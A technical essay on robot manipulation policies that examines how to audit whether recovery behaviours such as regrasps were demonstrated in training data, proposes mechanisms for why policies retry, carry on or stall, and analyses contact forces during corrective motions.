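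A person can watch an hour of fine-tuning demonstrations in full. For the 1,200 hours of the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a script would first have to find candidates for a person to review, such as places where the gripper closes, opens and closes again without lifting an object in between. The rare gripper reopenings that Larchenko and colleagues took to be untrained would be a good test case. "Almost no" training data showed the motion, so a few episodes may contain it, and the script could count them.

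Text labels are of little help in finding recoveries. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) notes that dataset builders often discard failed and nearly failed runs or label them only coarsely. If an operator drops a block, picks it up again and finishes the task, the label will usually mention the task but not the drop.

Searching by similarity is more promising. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) lists several tools for this, though they were designed to choose training data. Behavior Retrieval finds episodes relevant to a task, FlowRetrieval compares the motion visible in the images, and STRAP finds reusable pieces of episodes. STRAP's approach probably fits best here, because a regrasp may take up only three seconds of a two-minute recording.

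The same paper cites a finding by He and colleagues that Diffusion Policy, a common imitation method, often outputs action chunks close to its training trajectories. A useful check is therefore to look up the nearest neighbours, in the training data, of the chunks the robot executed during its recovery. A neighbour counts as a match only if the recorded episode also shows the failure just before the motion, since reaching for a cup looks much the same on the first attempt and the second.

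Pretraining data are larger and more mixed, so the search has to cover more than robot data. *EgoRecovery* (2026) combines robot data with recordings of people recovering from failures by hand. The human recordings don't directly train the part of the network that outputs robot actions, but they widen the range of failures it learns about. Such recordings may show a person performing a recovery that no robot operator performed.

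*π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's post announcing its newer VLA, illustrates how much work such a check can take. The company had not collected demonstrations of loading an air fryer and wanted to know where the model had learned what an air fryer was. "After a lot of searching", it found two of its own episodes in which a robot closes one, plus some data in DROID. Both episodes' labels contained the word "airfryer", but labels would seldom contain such a searchable word for a regrasp.

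If a person watches *n* randomly chosen episodes and finds no match, the share of matching episodes in the dataset is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 3,000 episodes without a match, this upper limit is 0.1%, so a dataset of two million episodes could still contain up to 2,000 matches.

The auditor also needs to test the search tool, and can do this by staging some recoveries of the kind in question, hiding them in the data and counting how many the tool finds. If the real search then finds nothing, that is useful evidence that the recovery was never demonstrated if the tool found 45 of 50 staged recoveries, but very weak evidence if it found only five.

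### Retraining without the matches

If the search finds 40 episodes that resemble the recovery, the auditor should remove all 40 at once and retrain the policy, because any one of them may be enough to teach the motion. Training a second policy without 40 randomly chosen episodes shows how much of the change comes from having less data. The auditor should train both policies several times, since two runs on identical data can behave differently.

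Ai, Amin and colleagues used such a control on a much larger scale in *π0.7*, the paper behind the post. They trained one model without the 20% of their data that had the most varied tasks and another without a random 20%. The first did much worse than the second on short tasks for which they had collected no robot data, so the gap came from the missing variety rather than the smaller quantity of data.

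The auditor then tests the retrained policies on the same failure. This is straightforward in simulation, where the auditor can reset the robot, the gripper and every object to the recorded failure before each attempt, as Liu and colleagues did when they recorded people recovering from failures. If the original policy regrasps the tipped cup in 60% of attempts, the control in 58% and the policy trained without the matches in 10%, the recovery depended on the matches.

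Most teams lack the resources to pretrain a large VLA again. Influence functions take less compute and estimate how a finished model would differ if one training example had been missing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a first-order approximation that predicts how a chosen measure of performance changes when the example's weight in the training loss changes slightly.

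This is harder for robots, as *CUPID* (2025) points out, because training compares single predictions with demonstrated actions, while success depends on many predictions in a row, and at run time there is no correct action to compare them with. The leave-one-out estimate can also miss the influence of duplicates. Each of the 40 episodes can look unimportant on its own, even if removing all 40 would eliminate the recovery.

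### Retries learned from play

An older experiment shows how easily a demonstrated recovery can be mistaken for an untrained one. In *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019) collected recordings of people steering a simulated arm around a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, three buttons and a block. The operators had no assigned task and did whatever they were curious about. The training program took random stretches of these recordings, treated the last state of each stretch as a goal, and trained the policy to output the actions that had led there. For comparison, Lynch and colleagues trained 18 behaviour-cloning policies, each on 100 expert demonstrations of a single task.

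With direct access to object positions, the play policy succeeded in 85.5% of trials across the 18 tasks and the expert-trained policies in 70.3%. The play policy also retried after failed attempts. In one run it closed the sliding door on the third attempt. In another it tried to pick up an upright block, knocked it over, and then picked it up from where it lay. Lynch and colleagues report that policies trained only on expert demonstrations did not behave like this. They call the evidence qualitative. It consists of example runs, with no count of how often either kind of policy retried.

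They suggest two explanations. The first is that play covers so many transitions between states that a policy that has gone wrong is often still in a state the data contain, with a recorded way from there to the goal. The second is that play includes accidents. For example, an operator lifts a block out of a drawer, drops it and picks it straight up again. Play data keep this sequence, which an expert dataset would leave out as a failed attempt.

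If the second explanation is right, people had demonstrated at least some of the retries that Lynch and colleagues call emergent, though nobody had intended or labelled them as demonstrations. The first explanation also casts doubt on whether the recovery from the knocked-over block was untrained. Picking up a block that lies flat is one of the 18 test tasks and an obvious thing to do in play, so the training data probably included blocks in that state.

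The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The training data also wasn't the only difference between the policies, since only the play policy received a goal state as input. Retraining would be easy, however, because Lynch and colleagues made the data available, the full play dataset lasts only about seven hours, and the simulator tracks the block's position at every moment. Someone could find every drop, delete the seconds around it, retrain the policy and check whether it still retries.

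### The claims for GEN-1, GEN-1.5 and π0.7

Generalist, a robotics company, makes a stronger claim for GEN-1, the model it announced in April 2026. In one task, the robot sorts car parts into kits and sometimes bumps a washer so far that it no longer has a proper grip on it. The robot may then put the washer down and grasp it again, push it partly into a slot to adjust the grip, or use its other hand to help. The company says these behaviours are "well outside the training distribution".

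It is unclear which training distribution this refers to. GEN-1 received about one hour of robot data per task, and an hour of clean sorting might well contain no bumped washer. Before that, it trained on over half a million hours of data. Its base model learned from wearable devices on people doing everyday activities, with no robot data. People who handle small parts put them down to get a better grip, press them against an edge and pass them from one hand to the other. The recordings very likely include some of this, though perhaps not with a washer. Generalist's announcement does not mention a search for such episodes, and watching all the recordings would take one person about 250 years of full-time work.

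GEN-1's training also included reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from its own attempts, and what the company calls multimodal human guidance. If the robot first found a regrasp by chance during practice and a reward then reinforced it, the regrasp would be undemonstrated, but calling it "not trained for" would be misleading because training shaped it directly.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) makes a narrower claim that is easier to check. GEN-1.5 can take a 3- to 12-second recording of a task as a prompt and attempt the task without further training. Generalist gave it two recordings together, one of unzipping a pencil pouch and one of taking money out of it. The robot did one task after the other, linking them with repositioning, regrasps and error recoveries that, according to the company, appear in neither recording.

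Anyone with the two clips could confirm that in a minute, but the clips don't cover the more than eight months of pretraining. The company seems to suspect that pretraining is the source. It reports that improvisation gets stronger with fewer fine-tuning steps, presumably because the model then stays closer to what it learned in pretraining.

Generalist did search the pretraining data for one behaviour. It fine-tuned the model on five minutes of people brushing a block into a bowl, then gave the robot a dustpan. The robot used the dustpan to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. A language search over 1,891,392 scenes found only activities that bore little resemblance to this. The company adds "to the best of our knowledge", and the caution is justified. A language search has a fair chance of finding a dustpan, because people mention dustpans when they describe a scene. It is much less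 likely to find a regrasp, so the result provides little evidence about the recoveries between the two prompts.

Physical Intelligence deliberately included failures in the training data of π0.7. Ai and colleagues report using failed demonstrations, autonomous runs by earlier models, and human interventions during such runs. Some of the autonomous runs come from the reinforcement learning of π\*0.6. Annotators marked segments in which the robot made a mistake, such as a missed grasp, and at run time the prompt specifies behaviour without mistakes. When π0.7 retries on a task from its training data, it has presumably been trained on retries. The researchers did exclude autonomous runs on the tasks they use to test generalisation, which removes the most direct way for recoveries on those tasks to enter the training data.

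They also trained a version without any autonomous evaluation runs, and it did worse on all four tasks, most clearly in successes per hour. This comparison resembles the fourth step of the audit, but it measured success and throughput, not retries, so it can't show whether the recoveries came from the autonomous runs.

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much data, it is hard to tell which tasks the model has never seen. A related skill may be in the data under another label or as an incidental part of another task. They argue that this makes little practical difference, because a model that recombines skills it has already learned is as useful as one that invents new ones. That seems right for a customer who wants the robot to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, but it is less convincing for an engineer who has to set limits on the recovery and needs a recorded example to start from.

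### What outsiders can check

Outsiders rarely have the data they need. According to *REKI* (2026), many VLAs come with public weights and often fine-tuning code, but without the exact pretraining mixture, and the strongest ones rely partly on private data. A customer who records the fine-tuning demonstrations can still complete the first two steps, which is enough to say that a recovery is absent from the fine-tuning data.

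Comparing the policy with one that had no robot pretraining further narrows down where a retry came from. If both learn from the same demonstrations and only the pretrained one retries, the retry probably draws on pretraining, whether the policy copied it or assembled it from parts. In tests on a low-cost arm, *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found that π0.5, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, recovered in 30.77% of the cases where it had an opportunity. ACT, a smaller policy without robot pretraining, recovered in 6.45% (2 of 31).

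Pretraining alone doesn't explain the gap, since SmolVLA, a small pretrained VLA, recovered only 3.23% of the time. These models also differ in size and design, so a cleaner test would train one architecture with and without the pretrained weights. Generalist did this for GEN-1's predecessor, GEN-0, which succeeded in 64% of trials on average with pretraining and 19% without, but it didn't publish recovery rates for either version.

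Another option is to test with material newer than the model. *RoboTrustBench* (2026) does this for a closed video-generation model that might have been trained on DROID. On 30 cases from a dataset released after the model, average scores differed from those on DROID by at most 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a robot, the equivalent would be a newly designed object, such as a 3D-printed clip with an unusual catch. If the robot frees the clip after it jams, it can't have copied a recording of that clip, though it could have copied the motion from a recording of another stuck part.

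A buyer can also ask the company which data "training distribution" refers to, how it defined the failure, and how many planted recoveries its search tool found. Physical Intelligence could use its mistake labels to find segments with a missed grasp and check what happened next. A company could also keep its dataset in-house and let an independent auditor submit a clip of a recovery and inspect the nearest matches on site.

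*REKI* pretrains its VLA on public data and releases everything from data curation to deployment, so anyone with enough computing power can carry out all four steps on it. With GEN-1 or GEN-1.5, an outsider can at most show that a regrasp is absent from the fine-tuning data or the prompt. Wherever the regrasp came from, a team that deploys such a model has never reviewed it and should test it as if it were new.

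## Explaining why a policy retries, carries on or stalls

Searching the training data can show whether anyone demonstrated a recovery, but not why a policy regrasps the cup in one run and, after a nearly identical slip, carries an empty gripper to the shelf in the next. The remedy depends on the cause. A policy that mistakes the stage of the task needs a better signal of what happened, while one that repeats the same miss needs some variation between attempts.

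Researchers have proposed several mechanisms to explain why a policy retries, carries on or stalls. More than one may be involved in a single episode, but each makes predictions that can be tested against a log or with a simple experiment.

### Replaying a recorded motion

The simplest explanation is that the policy retrieves the recorded motion whose situation looks most like the current one. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, tested this on Diffusion Policy, which produces action chunks by removing noise, much as flow matching does. They trained it to grasp a cup using 30 demonstrations, each with the cup at a different position on a table. Then they moved the cup between those positions, slid it out of the camera's view, added distracting objects, and replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

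To measure copying, they compared each output with the two closest training trajectories:

$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\text{output},\ \text{nearest})}{d(\text{nearest},\ \text{second nearest})}$$

where *d* is the average distance between matched points. An exact copy scores 1, and a path halfway between the two recordings scores 0.5. The policy almost exactly reproduced a training trajectory in every kind of test. When the cup stood between several training positions, the policy didn't blend the recordings but followed one of them. With images far from the training data, it fell back on one or two default trajectories.

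The cat result is a little less strange than it sounds, because the cup stayed at a training position and the policy also had a wrist camera, so part of its input was presumably normal. He and colleagues also built an explicit lookup table that finds the closest training observation and plays back the actions recorded there. On the training positions, the table grasped the cup every time, as Diffusion Policy did, so copying is enough for this task, though a network could reach the same result in another way.

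None of these tests included a failed grasp, so applying their results to the slipped cup is an extrapolation. After the slip, the cup's position on the table matches the start of a grasp, while the closed gripper and raised arm match carrying. If similarity in the network depends mainly on the cup, the nearest recording would be a first attempt at the grasp. Playing it back would produce a retry, an untrained recovery made entirely of ordinary demonstrated motion. If similarity depends mainly on the arm and gripper, the nearest recording would be of carrying, and the robot would carry on.

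A corrective motion that resembles no recording would be evidence against retrieval. The score should be calculated separately for each action chunk, because a regrasp could begin with a chunk from one demonstration and continue with a chunk from another. The score becomes unreliable where the data is dense, because the two nearest recordings are almost the same and the denominator is close to zero.

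The density of the training data may also change whether a policy copies that data or interpolates. He and colleagues found in toy experiments with points on a curve that a large network memorised sparse points but could interpolate between points that were close together. They caution that all their robot results come from a small dataset. A vision-language-action model (VLA) with thousands of hours of pretraining may copy much less.

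### Carrying on with an empty gripper

*FoRe* suggests two possible causes of persistence in VLAs, which fit the retrieval account. The first is that in successful demonstrations the arm's position is a good guide to the stage of the task, because an arm on its way to the shelf is always holding something. A network can therefore learn to infer the stage from the joint readings and ignore whether the grasp succeeded. After a missed grasp, the readings still look like transport, so the policy continues the transport motion. The second is that clean demonstrations contain few examples of turning back.

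Wu, Guan and Yang (2026), in *ACiT*, blame the images instead. A gripper closes further when it misses a cube than when it grasps one, and the arm doesn't take the usual load, so the robot's own sensors can detect the failure. The images are misleading because the cube is still in view, only displaced. Their policy puts an eight-frame history of each joint ahead of the images. In one recorded run, it missed a cube, backed off and succeeded on the next attempt. The other policies kept searching in place in the runs that were inspected. According to the paper, the demonstrations contain this back-off and retry, so the policy was trained on this recovery.

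The two diagnoses are compatible because the joint readings conflict after a missed grasp. The arm's position suggests that the robot is carrying the object, while the gap between the fingers suggests that the gripper is empty. Many of *FoRe*'s tests used a suction cup, which has no finger gap. The behaviours also differ, since *FoRe* sets out to explain why a robot carries on, while Wu and colleagues describe robots that got stuck.

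### Taking the choice of stage away from the network

FoRe's repair uses a force sensor to choose the stage. The method corrects the measured force for the arm's acceleration and sets a threshold between the noise of an empty gripper and the force of real contact. It then cuts each demonstration when the gripper is under a command to grasp and the force exceeds the threshold. One policy learns the approach and grasp from the first part, and another learns transport and placement from the rest.

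A separate retry policy starts as a copy of the approach policy and improves through reinforcement learning. It trains in simulation, where the arm starts in a pose from early transport and the object is still where it stood before the grasp. The policy makes several attempts from the same start, and each attempt receives a reward of 1 if the force stays up while the arm lifts, or 0 if the force drops.

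When the robot runs, it switches to the transport policy if it senses contact while the grasp command is on. If the force then falls to the threshold with the command still on, the robot has lost the object, and it uses the retry policy until contact returns. The robot checks the command as well as the force because force also drops when it puts an object down on purpose.

The results for VLA-Adapter, a small VLA, on 22 simulated suction tasks show how much each part contributes:

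| Version | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| VLA-Adapter alone | 69.2% |
| Separate stage policies, no triggered retries | 76.2% |
| The same, with the approach policy making the retries | 82.4% |
| The same, with the refined retry policy | 87.6% |

The approach policy learned only from successful demonstrations, yet having a controller run it after a failure added 6.2 points. Much of the motion needed for a retry was therefore already in the clean data, but the original policy failed to select it. Reinforcement learning added another 5.2 points, so poor selection was only part of the problem. Some of the 7 points gained by splitting the stages may also come from retries, since the approach policy keeps running until the gripper touches something.

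π0.5's success rate on the same tasks rose from 85.9% to 92.4%. In tests on a real arm with a suction cup, with 40 trials per task, π0.5's success rate rose from 48.3% to 70.0% and VLA-Adapter's rose from 26.7% to 51.7%. VLA-Adapter's success rate in simulation fell to 74.3% when the controller ignored force and used only the grasp command to decide when to switch.

These figures count completed tasks. They don't confirm that the joint readings caused the persistence, because a force sensor would correct the stage regardless of what caused the network's error. The practice states are also mild, because the object hasn't tipped or rolled in them. If the gripper never touches the object, the controller can't advance to transport or detect a failed grasp.

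### A release that never comes

A policy can stall even when nothing has gone wrong. In *VREgo*, Yu (2026) trained a policy on 40 demonstrations that one person recorded with a virtual-reality headset. The task was to put a block on a tray and then a cube on the block. In simulation, the policy placed the block in 94 of 100 layouts but completed both moves in two. In 49 layouts, it set the block down and kept holding it until time ran out.

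Yu examined each prediction in one such episode. The policy predicts a chunk of 50 steps, and the robot executes the first eight before the policy predicts again. Of the 155 chunks predicted while the gripper was closed, 144 included the release, always at step 48. The hand stayed still during the eight executed steps, so the policy received the same observation, predicted the same chunk again and never reached the release.

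The pause came from the demonstrator, who typically kept the hand still for about a second after setting an object down before spreading the fingers. A policy that receives only the current observation can't determine how much of that second has passed.

If this explanation is right, removing the pauses or executing the chunk as far as the release should end the stall, and both changes worked. After Yu retrained the policy on records with most of the still frames removed and the hand's path changed, the robot held the block to the end in an average of 5.5 out of 100 layouts. A rule that executes every planned release brought that number to zero.

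The rule wouldn't have helped the BEHAVIOR robot that closed its gripper on empty air if none of its predicted chunks included reopening it. An engineer can distinguish the two cases by logging the whole predicted chunk, including the part the robot never executes. The stall is a loop in replanning if the missing action keeps appearing at the end of the chunk, whereas the policy has no response to the state if the action never appears.

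*What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, by a student who entered the BEHAVIOR Challenge, describes another kind of stall. The robot jittered in place no matter how low the validation loss went. The student thinks the network had learned to continue whatever motion the joint readings indicated, so it never learned to start one. The team responded by hiding the joint readings in up to 60% of training. Success on navigation tasks also rose from roughly 30% to 100% when the robot executed 50 actions at a time instead of replanning at every step and averaging the predictions. With constant replanning, the robot sometimes tried to reopen a door that it was already passing through. Retrieval without memory would also produce this kind of retry, where the action has already succeeded. The account is anecdotal, and the team's final score was 1.78%.

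### Finding the input that keeps the robot going

Yu's method could also settle the disagreement over joint readings and images. He repeated each call to the policy with one input changed and compared the predicted actions. Flipping the input that records whether the gripper is open or closed changed the first predicted gripper command in 146 of 155 calls, while blanking the image never changed it.

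When a robot carries on after a missed grasp, an engineer can take the observation recorded just after the failure and replace one input at a time with its value from just before the grasp. If replacing the arm's joint readings makes the policy predict a new approach instead of transport, the result is consistent with FoRe's diagnosis. If the prediction changes only when the finger gap or the image is replaced, the diagnosis is wrong for that policy. Each altered observation is itself an unusual combination of inputs, so the engineer should repeat the test on several failures.

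The policy's inputs are worth checking first for errors. In a later version of Yu's system, the gripper sometimes closed several centimetres short of the cube, and the robot then moved the empty gripper to the block. The tracking software treated the nearest object as attached to the hand whenever the gripper closed within 20 cm of it. The policy's input therefore showed the cube in the gripper, and transport was the right response to that input.

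### Breaking a link between gripper and stage

Another explanation is that the policy combines pieces of ordinary behaviour that never occurred together in the data. *RoCoDA* (Ameperosa, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example, from a simulated robot trained to stack three blocks. In the demonstrations, the gripper closed only partway because there was always a block between the fingers. When the robot missed a grasp, the gripper closed completely and the robot couldn't continue.

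Ameperosa and colleagues create new training examples by mixing demonstrations. Their method splits each demonstration into phases wherever the gripper opens or closes, and works out which parts of the scene affect each other in each phase. Parts that don't interact can take their states from different recordings. While the arm travels between blocks without touching anything, how far the gripper is open affects nothing else, so they could vary it independently. The resulting policy reopened its gripper after a failed grasp and tried again, although no demonstration showed this.

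A likely reason is that a closed gripper no longer meant the robot was carrying a block, so the network had to infer the stage of the task from something else, such as the block's position. *FoRe* suggests that joint readings may provide the same kind of shortcut, but here the researchers removed the shortcut from the data.

The result is weaker evidence for recombination inside the network than it seems, because a policy could also produce the regrasp by retrieval from the enlarged dataset. The new examples pair an unusual gripper state with the ordinary next action, which comes close to demonstrating the first step of a recovery. Ameperosa and colleagues show regrasps in example images but don't count how often policies retried with and without mixing. Mixing raised success from 58.7% to 69.3% on the stacking task and from 45.0% to 47.0% on a task with a coffee machine, but it also varied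 other parts of the scene, so these gains may not come from regrasps.

Training on many tasks could unintentionally break the same link, because a drawer, a lid and a cup put the gripper in different states at similar arm positions. This might be why Larchenko and colleagues saw recoveries in their 50-task model that single-task models lacked. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control* also reports retries after training on 22 tasks. It says that no demonstration contained them, though it doesn't describe searching the data for them. Some of what companies call improvisation may have the same cause.

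This explanation can be tested by training two policies on the same number of examples, after removing from one dataset every frame in which a closed gripper holds nothing. Removing those frames restores the link between gripper and task stage. If both policies retry equally often, that link wasn't what prevented retries. Showing that the network itself recombines what it learned would also require a regrasp containing action chunks that match nothing in the training data, including the synthetic part.

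### Steering back to known states

A policy could also retry because something draws it back to states it knows. Cideron, Tabanpour and colleagues (2023), in *Get Back Here*, built this into a method called POIR, which adds planning to behaviour cloning. At every step it works as follows:

1. A group of 27 cloned networks suggests actions, and random noise turns these into 4,000 candidate sequences of five steps each.
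2. A learned model of the robot and its surroundings predicts the states to which each sequence leads.
3. A score favours states close to the demonstrations. One version uses the distance to the nearest recorded state, and another uses the disagreement between the cloned networks, on the assumption that it grows away from the data.
4. The robot executes the first action of the best sequence, and the process starts again.

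In simulated tasks with a cube and a can, the cloned policy reached for the object, closed the gripper and then continued as if it were holding the object, even when it had missed. After a miss, POIR lifted its gripper, came back down and grasped the object.

How these simulations represent a state helps explain this. For the can task, a state is 14 numbers, including the can's position. A raised gripper with the can still on the table is therefore far from every recorded state of carrying, and moving the gripper back towards the can reduces the distance. In a camera image, the same failure might change only a small patch of pixels. Cideron and colleagues acknowledge that the method may struggle with images and that they didn't try it on a real robot.

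Their success rates come from trials in which the arm started in unfamiliar positions, so they are only indirect evidence about retries. With five times the usual spread in starting positions, the version based on disagreement moved the can successfully in 75% of trials without any practice, compared with 38% for the cloned networks alone. On the easier task of lifting a cube, it succeeded in 77% of trials, compared with 85% for the cloned networks. The videos of retries show a version that had practised for 500,000 steps, so its model could have learned from the robot's own failures.

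Being close to known states isn't enough to complete a task. POIR never succeeded when its candidate actions were random instead of coming from the cloned networks. DAC, which rewards behaviour resembling the demonstrator's, sometimes kept retrying without touching the cube.

An ordinary cloned policy has no such planner, but if its actions are fixed targets in space, the controller alone can pull the arm back towards the recorded path in a similar way. An engineer can rule that out by using a policy that outputs offsets from the current position and displacing the arm a few centimetres after a miss. If the arm returns to the recorded path before the next grasp, that would suggest the policy itself corrects towards states it saw in the demonstrations. If the arm stays displaced or moves further away before trying again, that counts against this explanation.

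### Whether the next attempt is any different

None of these mechanisms guarantees that a retry improves the odds. Suppose the robot grasps the cup in 60% of first attempts and is allowed three attempts. If the attempts are independent, all three fail with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so the robot gets the cup in 93.6% of runs. If the attempts are identical and the cup hasn't moved, a retry fails for the same reason as the first attempt, and the success rate stays at 60%.

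Most robots probably fall somewhere in between, because some situations are harder than others. For instance, the robot might succeed 90% of the time when the cup's handle faces away and 30% when the handle is in the way, with both cases equally common. First attempts would still succeed 60% of the time overall, but most misses would come from the hard case.

| Relation between attempts | Second attempt succeeds after one miss | Third succeeds after two misses | Success within three attempts |
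| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 60% | 60% | 93.6% |
| Half the situations easy, half hard | 37.5% | 31.2% | 82.8% |
| Identical | 0% | 0% | 60% |

A failed attempt can also prevent later ones from succeeding. If every miss has a 20% chance of knocking the cup out of reach, the overall success rate is only 85.3%, even when the attempts are otherwise independent.

A policy that generates actions from random noise can produce a different chunk when it draws new noise, but not every policy has this source of variation. VLA-Adapter computes its actions without noise. Yu drew the noise once per evaluation and reused it for every chunk, which made the policy deterministic. In the experiments by He and colleagues, randomness only affected which recorded trajectory the policy followed, so new noise may change very little if only one recorded approach fits the scene.

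The success rate of second attempts is the first thing to extract from the logs. If first attempts succeed 60% of the time and second attempts fail in all five episodes, it is hard to believe that the attempts are independent, since the chance of five such failures would be 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Distinguishing a second-attempt success rate of 37.5% from one of 60% takes roughly 40 second attempts.

A low success rate on second attempts doesn't by itself show that the robot repeated its motion, because hard situations also lower the rate. The engineer has to line up both attempts at the moment the fingers start to close and compare where the gripper was relative to the cup. If the two positions differ by less than a millimetre in episode after episode, the attempts are practically identical. If they differ by a centimetre and both attempts fail, the situation is probably hard. The engineer also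 has to check whether the cup moved, because a miss that nudges it can change the next attempt even when the policy is deterministic.

To test whether new noise could help, the engineer can feed the observation from the start of the second attempt back into the policy 100 times, with new noise each time. If all 100 chunks close the gripper at the same spot, redrawing the noise won't help. If the closing positions spread over a centimetre but the robot closed the gripper at the same spot in its real attempts, the software is probably reusing its noise, which is easy to change. This test needs a log of the full observations and the random seed as well as the executed actions.

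More variation between attempts can help a policy whose aim is biased, but it makes a policy that aims correctly less reliable. Suppose a badly calibrated camera makes the policy aim 8 mm too far left, the grasp tolerates an error of 5 mm either way, and noise spreads the aim with a standard deviation of 2 mm. Each attempt then succeeds about 7% of the time, and at least one of three independent attempts succeeds about 19% of the time. Doubling the spread to 4 mm raises these figures to 23% and 54%, but it lowers the single-attempt success rate of a correctly aimed policy from 99% to 79%. Recalibrating the camera is the better fix, and it is a good place to start if every logged attempt misses on the same side.

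## Finding where corrective motions apply too much force

An attempt that misses in free air only wastes time, but if the gripper or the object in it is already touching something, another attempt also presses on that contact. This can happen without the policy commanding a force, because most policies output positions, and the force depends on where the position target lies relative to whatever is in the way.

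### From a position target to a force

Arms that work in contact often run under impedance control, the spring-like behaviour in the earlier example of a target below a tabletop. *Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation* (2026) compares the spring to a rubber band between the arm and its target. Once the arm has stopped moving,

$$\text{force} = \text{stiffness} \times \text{offset}$$

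where the offset is the distance between the commanded and the actual position. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and a target 5 cm past the obstacle, the arm pushes with 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg mass. Nobody commanded 100 newtons. The policy asked for a position 5 cm further on, as it would have done with nothing in the way.

The force rises as long as the target keeps moving. If the target moves at 2 cm per second against a rigid obstacle, the force rises by 40 newtons every second. How far it can rise depends on how the policy expresses its targets. The figures below assume the same speed and stiffness, and a controller without a force limit.

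| Form of the target | What happens at a rigid obstacle | Highest force in 5 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed positions in space, the deepest one 3 cm past the obstacle | Force rises until the target stops moving | 60 N |
| Offsets from the arm's measured position at the start of each 0.8-second chunk | Force rises during a chunk and falls back when the next one starts | 32 N |
| Offsets from the previous target | Force rises for as long as the policy advances | 200 N |

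Two policies with the same validation loss can therefore press on the same obstacle with very different force. An engineer can find out which row applies by plotting the commanded and measured positions during a jam.

The stretched spring also stores energy, which grows with the square of the offset. At 5 cm and 2,000 newtons per metre, it holds 2.5 joules. If the obstacle suddenly gives way, that is enough to bring a 5 kg moving mass to 1 metre per second, ignoring damping. *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* (2026) warns of this sudden acceleration and recommends bounding the offset. A softer spring lowers the force for a given offset, but the paper's main concern is that a soft arm with a bounded offset may be unable to turn or push something that resists, even when the policy commands the right motion.

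### Contacts that look the same to a camera

A gripper pushing on a rigid table with 100 newtons is in almost the same place as one pushing with 10, so the camera image and joint positions barely change. The gap between the arm's target position and its actual position does change. The controller calculates this gap continuously, but a policy that receives only images and joint positions does not receive it.

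Camera images can also fail to show the contact itself. *ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the body of a charger can block the view of its pins. *PhaForce* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) notes that a plug jammed on the rim of a socket can look just like a fully seated one when their positions differ by about a millimetre. The robot should let go of a seated plug but back away from a jammed one.

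In *Never Too Late for Force*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used human corrections on a real arm to improve π0.5, once from images alone and once with their force-aware method, LIFT. One task was to push a book into a gap on a shelf. The image-only policy couldn't reliably detect when the book had reached the back, so it sometimes kept pushing after full insertion and sometimes let go too early. In another task, the robot had to lower a ring onto a pole. When the ring was slightly off centre, the image-only policy kept pushing down, which tilted the ring and jammed it.

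At their best checkpoints, LIFT scored 0.6 on both tasks, and the image-only policy scored 0.4 with the book and 0.3 with the ring. These scores measure task completion, not how hard either policy pushed.

Adding a force reading doesn't necessarily stop the pushing. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of LIFT that received only the latest force measurement, and it typically kept pushing against the shelf even under a large force after the book had reached the back of the gap. A single reading is ambiguous because friction in a tight gap might produce 20 newtons while the book is still sliding in, and the back of the shelf might produce the same force once the book arrives. A short history of readings distinguishes the two cases, since the force stays fairly level while the book slides and climbs when the book stops. LIFT encodes such a history and updates its actions within a chunk.

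The single reading caused a different problem with the ring, where a spike from a collision could send the arm swinging back and forth or far away from the pole. Xiang and colleagues tested touch-sensing versions of two image-based policies on six tasks and found no meaningful improvement over the originals. They suspect that the sensors covered too little of the hand and that the policies had trouble turning touch into suitable actions.

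### Retries that start from a worse contact

Suppose a robot holds a plug that sticks out 20 mm from its fingers. The plug hits the rim of the socket, and the force rotates it 5 degrees in the grip. The tip is now about 1.7 mm off, although the arm is in the correct position. If the policy repeats its approach, the plug hits the rim again, probably harder on one side, and rotates further. Wang and colleagues list this rotation as a common failure in plug tests of the policies they compared with PhaForce. They consider it difficult to correct without demonstrations that include large reorientations.

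*Visual Sim-to-Real Learning for Robotic Insertion under Geometric Variations* (2026) describes a robot that places steel reinforcing bars into slotted racks. In about 20% of the insertions on the real robot, the bar hit the rack first, and the policy backed it out and tried again until it went in. In some other runs, the policy kept rotating the bar after a collision to slide it into the slots instead of backing out. The grip couldn't transmit enough torque to overcome friction, so the bar turned in the gripper until it was beyond recovery. The policy had learned in simulation, and the paper attributes this failure to differences between simulated and real contact.

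Backing out also helps mechanically, because it brings the target back to the free side of the obstacle and unloads the spring. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, a robot that only shifts sideways while its target is still 2 cm too deep starts the next attempt with 40 newtons on the contact. Sliding under that load can scrape the part or turn it in the grip. *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies* (2025) reports that moving the tool away and starting again could address three kinds of failure in its wrench-and-nut task, including a wrench stuck by friction and a nut that had rotated.

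A success rate doesn't show how much force a policy applied while correcting an error. A policy that seats a plug on its third attempt gets the same score whether it backed off between attempts or kept pressing the plug against the socket.

### A simulated contact test with a 60-newton limit

*PAC-ACT* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the forces that three cloned policies apply: ACT, Diffusion Policy and π0.5. In the paper's simulation, an arm with a thin probe follows the inner edge of a rubber-and-metal ring and must touch four regions of it. The ring's position varies by up to 2 cm between episodes. All three policies learned from 800 successful demonstrations, and each issues a position target ten times a second. The simulator has a force sensor at the probe, but the policies receive only two camera images and the joint angles.

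In the force test, each policy ran for 50 episodes of 300 steps (30 seconds) each. Pang and colleagues set the safety limit at 60 newtons. The last column shows ACT after reinforcement learning, which they call PAC-ACT.

| Measure | ACT | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 | PAC-ACT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean force | 38.7 N | 12.3 N | 33.0 N | 3.9 N |
| Readings above 30 N | 15.0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 0.3% |
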